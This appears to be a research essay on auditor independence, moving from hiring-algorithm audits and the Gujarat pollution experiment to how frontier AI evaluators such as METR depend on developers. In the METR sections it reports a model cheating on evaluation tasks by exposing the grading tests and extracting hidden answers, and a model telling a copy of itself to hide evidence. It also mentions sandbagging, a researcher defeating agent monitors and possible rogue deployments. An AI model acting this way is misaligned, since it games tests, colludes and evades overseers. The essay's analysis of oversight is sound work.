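The biggest difference from the 2020 contract was the research question. The audit contract had fixed the standard of fairness in advance, but the data agreement described a study of whether the same people faced rejection everywhere, and added that the researchers would "perform various group-level analyses". That wording was loose enough to let them test every position for adverse impact. The agreement also mentions no payment, but the freedom to choose the analysis probably mattered more, because the auditors had been free to publish bad news too,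 yet had agreed not to examine some of the areas where they might have found it.

Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the study. Neither Harver nor the 2020 auditors seem to have published a reply. However, the researchers thank Christo Wilson, who led the audit, for his feedback, and Frida Polli, pymetrics' former chief executive, for help with the data.

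The researchers worry, probably rightly, that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They had no comparable records from HireVue or any other vendor, so pymetrics now has a published record of adverse impact largely because it gave outsiders access to its data. A vendor that refuses access avoids that risk, so the researchers want legislators to consider making access compulsory.

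## Does an auditor chosen and paid by the audited company report differently?

Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit often do report differently. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors hired by the factories falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. A package of reforms removed about four-fifths of those false reports. It is harder to tell which part of the arrangement caused them, and this matters for HireVue and pymetrics because their auditors depended on them in some ways but not others.

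### Five ways to influence an auditor

| What the company controls | How this could change the report | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The company picks someone it expects to be lenient | Auditors picked by companies report better results than randomly assigned ones do for similar products |
| Payment | The auditor softens a finding to be sure of the fee | The same auditor reports differently when someone else pays, or when the fee can't depend on the result |
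| Repeat work | The auditor protects future income | Reports are kinder when the auditor could win more work from the company than when a rule forbids it |
| Scope | The audit leaves out the questions most likely to have bad answers | An auditor who is free to choose the questions finds more problems outside the agreed scope than inside it |
| Access | The company supplies the evidence and holds back what looks bad | Findings get worse when the auditor picks the files, the interviewees or the day of the visit |

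All five tests also need an independent measurement of what the auditor assessed, because a favourable report may be correct, and a company may pick an auditor for being competent rather than lenient.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

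Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the treatment group, four things changed during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, whatever the report said.
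- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The median back-check took place 10 days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

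Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the control factories, without warning the auditors. The researchers' estimates imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | According to the back-check | According to the auditor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hired the auditor | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

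The false readings looked deliberate. For airborne particles, auditors at the control factories put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Some auditors were probably also skipping measurements. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but control factories reported paying about 24,000 on average.

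Some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked for a treatment factory. This suggests that the difference between the groups was not simply due to better auditors in the treatment group. When the researchers compared the same firms' readings with back-checks, the result pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

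About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the treatment factories' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly either, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

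Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of the reform. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A central pool would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checked could still take a bribe.

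The evidence on the separate effect of each part of the treatment is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomized its timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the main result, since an auditor who faced no checks could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately.

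The package removed the factory's control over three of the five routes (choice, payment and repeat work) at the same time, and it also added monitoring. It left the other two, scope and access, unchanged. Regulations fixed the pollutants and the report format for every factory, and factories in both groups knew in advance when the auditor was coming. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an auditor's dependence on the company can corrupt the answer to a fixed question. It does not show what happens when the audited company helps choose the question, which was the main weakness of the pymetrics audit.

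### Bias without a bribe

An honest auditor may still see things the client's way. This is a subtler concern about HireVue's and pymetrics' auditors than invented data, which few people would accuse them of. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

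Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). When the auditors instead had to say what the right figures were, the first group was again more generous to the company, but not significantly.

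Eight points is a modest effect, but the pressure was very weak because the auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They were also alert to bias, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that experts valued at $14 million. The advisers then privately estimated the company's value, with a cash reward for coming close to the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. It made no significant difference whether an adviser received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. The advisers knew their role had biased them but greatly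 underestimated how much.

The finding about pay is one of the better arguments that money matters less than people assume, but with only 56 advisers across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The advisers also started out partisan, which auditors are not supposed to be. If the result applies to auditors, a flat fee like the one Northeastern received from pymetrics would remove a temptation but not the sympathy that comes from working for someone.

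### When a kinder rating is a better one

A change in who paid for credit ratings created a natural experiment. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed.

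The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, such as on bonds likely to bring it higher fees.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same period, despite this apparently clear evidence of bias. It compared the ratings with what later happened to the companies. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has a contract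 with.

Both studies found that ratings rose, but they differ on whether the higher ratings were wrong. The later study has the better test because it compares the ratings with outcomes, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. But Jiang and colleagues found rises only where more was at stake, which is hard to explain by private information alone, unless that information happens to matter most for those same bonds. Either way, a favourable audit by an auditor the company pays isn't enough to establish bias.

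Having someone else pay can also replace one conflict of interest with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which raters working for investors favoured the investor's position, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. Similarly, an employer that commissioned an audit of HireVue's software while already using it would not want the audit to show that it had been discriminating.

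### The case for letting companies choose and pay

One argument for commissioned audits is that auditors depend on their reputation. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that reputation keeps credit ratings sound, and that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them has. When the law requires a certificate, a client may want it without caring about the information. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a factory could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. Nobody required HireVue or pymetrics to commission an audit, so a report that convinced nobody would have been a waste of money.

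But reputation helps only if the people who choose the auditor want an honest one. In Gujarat, an audit firm could profit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with a few large auditors, but add that recent American history suggests even this isn't enough without a regulator. The Northeastern team's standing depended largely on other academics, who would have been impressed by a damning result, while ORCAA needed companies to keep hiring it.

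The second argument is that companies know their own systems best, so an auditor needs their help. The bond ratings study from 2014 supports this, and so does the pymetrics audit, which would have been impossible without the company's code. This is a good reason for auditors to cooperate with a company, and perhaps to stay with the same one for several years. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial audits, where auditors need time to learn a client's books. But needing the company's help is not a reason to let it pick the auditor, because a regulator could assign one and order the company to cooperate.

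The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics took payment because unpaid auditing excludes most of the people able to do it. They were right, but auditors can be well paid by someone other than the company they examine. Gujarat's assigned auditors earned nearly twice the usual fee, and the money came from a central pool. Somebody has to fund such a pool, though, and the Northeastern team had no obvious one to turn to in 2020.

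### What older audit systems imply for AI

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection for lessons for AI audits. The other evidence it cites mostly agrees with the evidence from Gujarat. For example, car owners who can choose their own emissions tester pick lenient ones, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

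Some of the evidence is mixed. In one study, auditors who hoped to sell a client other services did worse statutory audits, but the same hope had no effect on the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. Research on forcing auditors to rotate is also inconclusive. A new auditor may take a fresh look but lacks the expertise the old one had built up.

Less research exists on access, but it points to the same worry. A review of labour monitoring at the accounting firm PwC found that the firm's audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. HireVue's staff probably ran the analyses that ORCAA asked for, which would have put ORCAA in a comparable position.

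Raji and colleagues conclude that when a company selects and pays the auditor, decides the auditor's scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself. They criticize both hiring audits on these grounds. They say HireVue controlled the scope and publicity of ORCAA's audit, and that pymetrics compromised its auditors' independence by helping to frame their questions.

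The description fits HireVue better than pymetrics. pymetrics could not have stopped its auditors from publishing a failing result, a safeguard that no internal audit offers. *Outsider Oversight* also recommends narrow questions based on existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular section of the Fair Housing Act. The Northeastern team's question about the four-fifths rule was almost exactly that kind of question. The objection must therefore be to pymetrics' part in choosing the question, not to how narrow the question was.

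In every older system in the survey where the audited party picks and pays the auditor, the auditor needs accreditation. Nobody accredited auditors of hiring algorithms in this way in 2020, so the two vendors' audits shared the older systems' riskiest feature, an auditor chosen and paid by the audited company, but lacked the usual safeguard. Accreditation is not much of a guarantee, though. Gujarat's auditors had to renew theirs every two years, could work for a factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report, but they still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as compliant.

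### How much of this applies to HireVue and pymetrics?

Nobody assigned a second auditor to pymetrics or HireVue, so we can't measure how differently an independent one would have reported. In Gujarat, engineering colleges back-checked the auditors by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. To do the same for pymetrics, a second team would have to recalculate the ratios for the same model on the same test group. The 2026 study isn't a back-check because it examined pymetrics' real applicants instead. ORCAA published no ratios for HireVue that a second team could recalculate.

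The evidence on outright falsification is the part that applies least to audits of hiring algorithms. Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost, to clients who mostly wanted the paperwork. The Northeastern team had a substantial budget, a fixed fee and the freedom to publish, and nothing suggests that they or HireVue's auditors made anything up.

The experiment with accountants is closer to what HireVue's auditors did. ORCAA had to judge which concerns were most pressing, and Landers had to judge whether the gaps he found critically undermined HireVue's approach. Neither question has a clear answer, and people tend to move towards their client's view on such questions. We can guess the direction of any bias from this, but not its size. Landers's criticisms show he resisted it at least some of the time.

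The best evidence on the effect of scope is the pymetrics case. The auditors asked a narrow question and found a favorable answer, while Bommasani and colleagues asked a wider one about real applicants and found a less favorable answer, as one would expect if scope matters. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show that pymetrics chose the narrow question to avoid the wider one.

Neither an honest auditor nor random assignment of auditors would correct for vendors that expect to fail and so never ask for an audit. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year even though they risked closure under the law. The researchers suspected that especially dirty control factories were among them. If evasion is that common when audits are legally required, it is probably far more common when they are voluntary.

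## Who chooses, pays and gives access to the evaluators of frontier AI models?

Developers of frontier models choose most of the outsiders who test those models before release, but don't always pay them. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, takes no fees from the companies whose models it evaluates. It still needs their permission to test an unreleased model and relies on them for much of the information it uses to interpret the results.

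### Five evaluators and their money

| Evaluator | What it is | Who funds it | What developers give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Access and free use of models, but no fees |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Partly the organisations it works for | Access and, generally, a market-rate fee |
| Irregular | Private security company | Investors and customers | Access and fees |
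| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxpayers | Access by voluntary agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body within the Commerce Department | Taxpayers | Access by voluntary agreement |

METR names its main donors on its website. They include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave the free use of developers' models as another example.

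Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, takes the opposite view of fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, and it generally asks clients to pay the market price. Its pay cannot depend on the result. It also turns down grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and employees with a financial interest in such an organisation must stay out of the evaluation.

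Apollo's rules would stop a developer from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring someone else next time. METR avoids the problem that fees create, but only because it can raise money elsewhere. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Few evaluators could fund themselves this way, which is much the same reason the Northeastern team gave for taking pymetrics' money.

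Irregular, which tests how well models can hack, depends on developers for both revenue and access. The two government institutes need no revenue from developers, but their governments set them up to test unreleased models by agreement, so they also need developers' consent. Governments have other influence, though. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and at the government's request first released the models only to a small group of partners. A nonprofit evaluator that made such a request would be unlikely to get the same response.

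### What did METR get to see of GPT-5.6 Sol?

METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, on 26 June, the day the model launched. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which OpenAI normally hides from customers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for letting a model work on a computer, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for publication.

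METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its software tasks. It then has the model attempt them all and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

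Sol cheated too often for METR to make a reliable estimate, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

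| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust, but still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own tests could not have supported it.

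OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which a model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, reasoning that a company able to catch and report such behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. This is reasonable, though it means that a developer's admissions count partly in its favour. METR also said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It could not check for that by testing a model before release, because the check "requires deep access to internal systems".

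### Ten days in November

METR published a more detailed log of its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The log shows how little time evaluators can have, even when the developer cooperates.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR received an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR received access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions |
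| 7 November | METR received another checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint of 7 November was the final one |
| 12 November | OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 November | METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report |
| 19 November | METR published the report |

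METR based the report on results produced after the notice about the bug, except where the report clearly referred to an early checkpoint. It therefore had about two days to produce new results before it sent the draft, and a week before publication. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to almost six hours.

The evaluation had gaps that more time might have closed. METR wanted to know whether the model would do better with OpenAI's Codex software than with METR's, but could not run both on exactly the same tasks. It also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, in only 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning, 11 of them from an early checkpoint on one set of research tasks. It found none, but drew no confident conclusion from so small a sample. In an earlier test, its automated detector had caught 79% of the artificial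 examples of sandbagging.

More transcripts would not have solved the underlying problem, which was that OpenAI might have penalised the model during training for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning. The model might then have learned to leave them out, and clean transcripts would be weak evidence that it had none. Only OpenAI knew whether it had trained the model this way, so METR asked the company, using a checklist it had introduced for its evaluation of GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), the checklist increased METR's confidence in the GPT-5 results.

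OpenAI gave several assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
- It had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company.

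METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed that they were true. ORCAA had also taken HireVue's word on some matters, but METR ran its own tests as well and told readers which conclusions depended on which assurances.

METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months, allowing for the possibility that the company was already using better ones internally. It guessed that these were 60 days ahead and calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. OpenAI then provided confidential information that made METR more confident in a ceiling of 20 hours. Readers can follow METR's calculation, but they cannot check the information OpenAI provided.

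### Which developers invite METR, and for which risks?

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model reports that METR published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers: seven with OpenAI, three with Anthropic and two with both. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which METR could test without an invitation because the two companies had released them for anyone to run.

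The list contains no partnership report on a model from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Those companies may have refused, or METR may have lacked the time or seen less reason to test their models. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with AI companies as well as their secrets (METR, 2026), so the public might never learn that a developer had turned down an evaluation.

Developers that do work with METR have given it very different kinds of access.

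| Developer | What METR did | Timing | Main risk or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release | 4 to 14 November 2025, from first access to draft report | Automated AI research; models surviving and spreading without human control |
| Anthropic | Reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026 | Sabotage by the model |
| Anthropic | Tried to defeat part of its system for monitoring AI agents | Three weeks; published March 2026 | Whether an agent could escape notice |
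| OpenAI | Tried to defeat its system for monitoring AI agents, with Redwood Research | Three weeks; published October 2026 | The same |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Tested internal models and studied private information | February to March 2026 | Loss of control across the company |

Much of METR's work with Anthropic is reviewing the company's own arguments. For the first such review, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both can judge whether the redactions mislead the public. METR still had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith. METR (2026) again received an unredacted report for Claude Opus 4.6. For a later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, the company answered more than two dozen questions. METR noted that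 the report under review relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

Such a review can reveal more than a test of the model, because the reviewer learns how the developer reached its conclusions. But it starts from the developer's argument, much as pymetrics' auditors started from the company's fairness guarantee. A reviewer is more likely to notice a weak step in the argument than a danger the developer never considered.

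Developers also decide which models to submit. METR's list includes no report on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, or on the company's existing Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which may explain why Opus 5 has no report but not why Fable 5 has none. Other evaluators may have tested both models, and METR may have examined related ones in its company-wide project. But when outside testing is arranged model by model, the public cannot easily tell whether anyone has independently tested a developer's most capable system for a particular risk.

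The company-wide project in the last row of the table was an attempt to fix this. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess each company periodically, instead of testing one model just before its release. It then negotiated agreements with four developers, and its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), described technical access, non-public information and a private report for each company. With a fixed schedule, launch dates should have less effect on how long an evaluation lasts. METR ran a second exercise between August and October 2026. Both exercises depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

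### The FrontierMath case

OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, was different, because the company paid for the test itself. Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. Models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored below 2% on it. In December OpenAI unveiled a new model, o3, which scored just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch did not reveal until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

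In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection to OpenAI. Their nondisclosure agreements covered only the secrecy of the problems. According to The Decoder's account of the post, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose. He wrote that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement". He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them.

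Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the announcement of o3.

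The contract therefore prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI in November, but Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Many of them didn't know, and some of the mathematicians might have declined to help an AI company if Epoch had told them.

OpenAI's access could have inflated the score if the company had trained o3 on the problems or, more subtly, compared several versions of the model on them and kept the one that did best. There is no evidence that it did either. OpenAI reportedly denied using the data to guide o3's development at all, and it had little time to do so, since the mathematicians were still writing problems that autumn. But nobody outside the company could confirm this.

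Besiroglu pointed to a holdout set of problems, kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could independently verify a model's ability. But this set was not finished when OpenAI announced its score, as bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but that "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set, The Decoder reported. For a month, Epoch could not confirm the best-known score on its benchmark.

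The finished set was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and see the questions, but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising them. It offers less protection against a company that works out the answers itself or trains its model on similar problems, although either would take a deliberate effort to cheat.

OpenAI's ownership also gave it an advantage even if it acted honestly. Its researchers could study the problems to see where their models failed, while rival developers could not see them without OpenAI's permission. Epoch defended industry sponsorship by saying that good benchmarks are expensive and that it had approached several funders before OpenAI agreed. This is a fair point, and Epoch did keep the right to publish bad scores, but a sponsor can pay for a test without owning it.

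Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. By then OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems, so the promise applied to its continuing relationship with Epoch. Epoch now also publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more, including a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The promise to disclose sponsorship matters more than this list, because a list of donations need not include commissioned work. The pymetrics auditors took the simpler step of posting their contract.

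### Which kinds of dependence remain?

A company can influence an auditor by choosing it, paying it, offering it repeat work, setting the scope of the audit and controlling access. METR has removed most of the influence from payment, but free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of a model, restore a little of it. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR checked 385 runs on its more demanding tasks for cheating and allowed each attempt up to 32 million tokens, or at most 12.3 billion in total. At $10 per million, an assumed price on the high side, that many tokens would have cost about $123,000. METR's total bill would be much larger because it also uses free tokens for research and engineering. It could probably afford to pay for an evaluation, but it can't buy access to a model that the developer hasn't released.

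METR may therefore gain more from being invited back than from a fee. It told its supporters that the $71 million would fund risk assessments, studies of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents. METR can do much of this work well only with the companies' help. If developers stopped inviting it, donors might find it less useful. So an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have a financial reason to stay on good terms with that company.

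There are signs that METR can deliver bad news and keep its access. Four months after it reported Sol's record rate of cheating, it published the results of its employee's three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring system, which had revealed several new vulnerabilities. But METR's overall verdicts on Sol and Codex-Max were reassuring, so they are little evidence of how a developer would treat an evaluator that declared its new flagship model too dangerous to release.

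It is also hard to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic chose METR for being lenient, since METR's stated mission is to warn the world about losing control of AI. pymetrics had likewise hired auditors known for finding problems. A proper test would compare METR's findings with those of randomly assigned evaluators, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, but no one has done this. METR's three uninvited reports can't provide that comparison, because they cover different models that were already public.

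METR seems to have more control over scope than pymetrics' auditors did. It chose which two dangers to examine in Codex-Max and openly left out others, including misuse and the model's alignment (whether its goals match what people intend). But access also limits what an evaluator can sensibly ask, even when no contract excludes the question. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had considered whether the model might sabotage its own developer. It dropped this question for Codex-Max, partly because a convincing answer might require "much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer".

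METR's experience in early 2026 suggests that access also affects evaluators' conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that access to four companies' internal models and private information let METR draw a conclusion without the caveats of its earlier projects. METR found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR had asked a different question about Codex-Max, and models had improved since, so we can't attribute the more worrying conclusion to access alone.

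METR's work inside Anthropic is clearer evidence. A METR researcher with access to internal systems acted as a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Reassuringly, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they might read a model's reasoning. METR could learn both facts only because Anthropic gave it internal access, which let it do more than send questions to a finished model.

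## How do AI developers report what outside evaluators found?

METR has published serious criticism of AI developers under agreements that let those developers remove confidential information from its reports. One agreement also let the developer block a report entirely. HireVue broadened its auditor's main finding by changing a word inside a quotation. AI developers don't seem to do this often, but outsiders can catch it only when the evaluator has published its own text.

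### Who can change an evaluator's report?

The developer writes and edits its own system card, including any summary of outside tests. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had a section on METR's evaluation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all put their scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests in public model cards in 2025. Evaluators may also publish their own reports, which the developer can change or delay if their agreement allows it. Sometimes both sides publish on the same day, or the developer quotes the evaluator on a launch page.

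Some findings may never be published. In its early 2026 project on four companies, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. If so, readers can't tell whether another company took part and left.

METR's terms have varied from one project to the next.

| METR's project | What the developer could do before publication | What changed, by METR's account |
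|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text | METR cut details of OpenAI's assurances, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text | Nothing in the conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about the model's training |
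| Report on four companies, 2026 | Companies saw a draft a week ahead but did not have to approve it | METR removed some supporting details and made minor edits |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information and comment on the draft | METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the GPT-5 cuts on the forum LessWrong and said they did not affect the conclusions or tone.

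For Codex-Max and Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not judge METR's views on safety. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR published one such conclusion, a reassuring ceiling of 20 hours for the time horizon of OpenAI's upcoming models. If the same confidential information had pointed to a much higher ceiling, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from saying so. METR told readers not to treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

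Anthropic's veto over the review of Opus 4.6 was even broader. It had one useful limit: Anthropic let METR say publicly, at any time, that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it was never published, as METR explains in an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, as the pymetrics auditors' agreement did in 2020.

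A developer can also influence a report without using any of these rights. METR disclosed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it was conscious the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It said this affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR made a similar admission about its report on the four companies, and added that it had refrained from making some unflattering claims. These disclosures are to METR's credit and make its assurances about its conclusions easier to believe, but they also suggest that its wording is probably a little gentler than its private opinion.

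### Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot of the model, from before the end of training, and advised against releasing that version.

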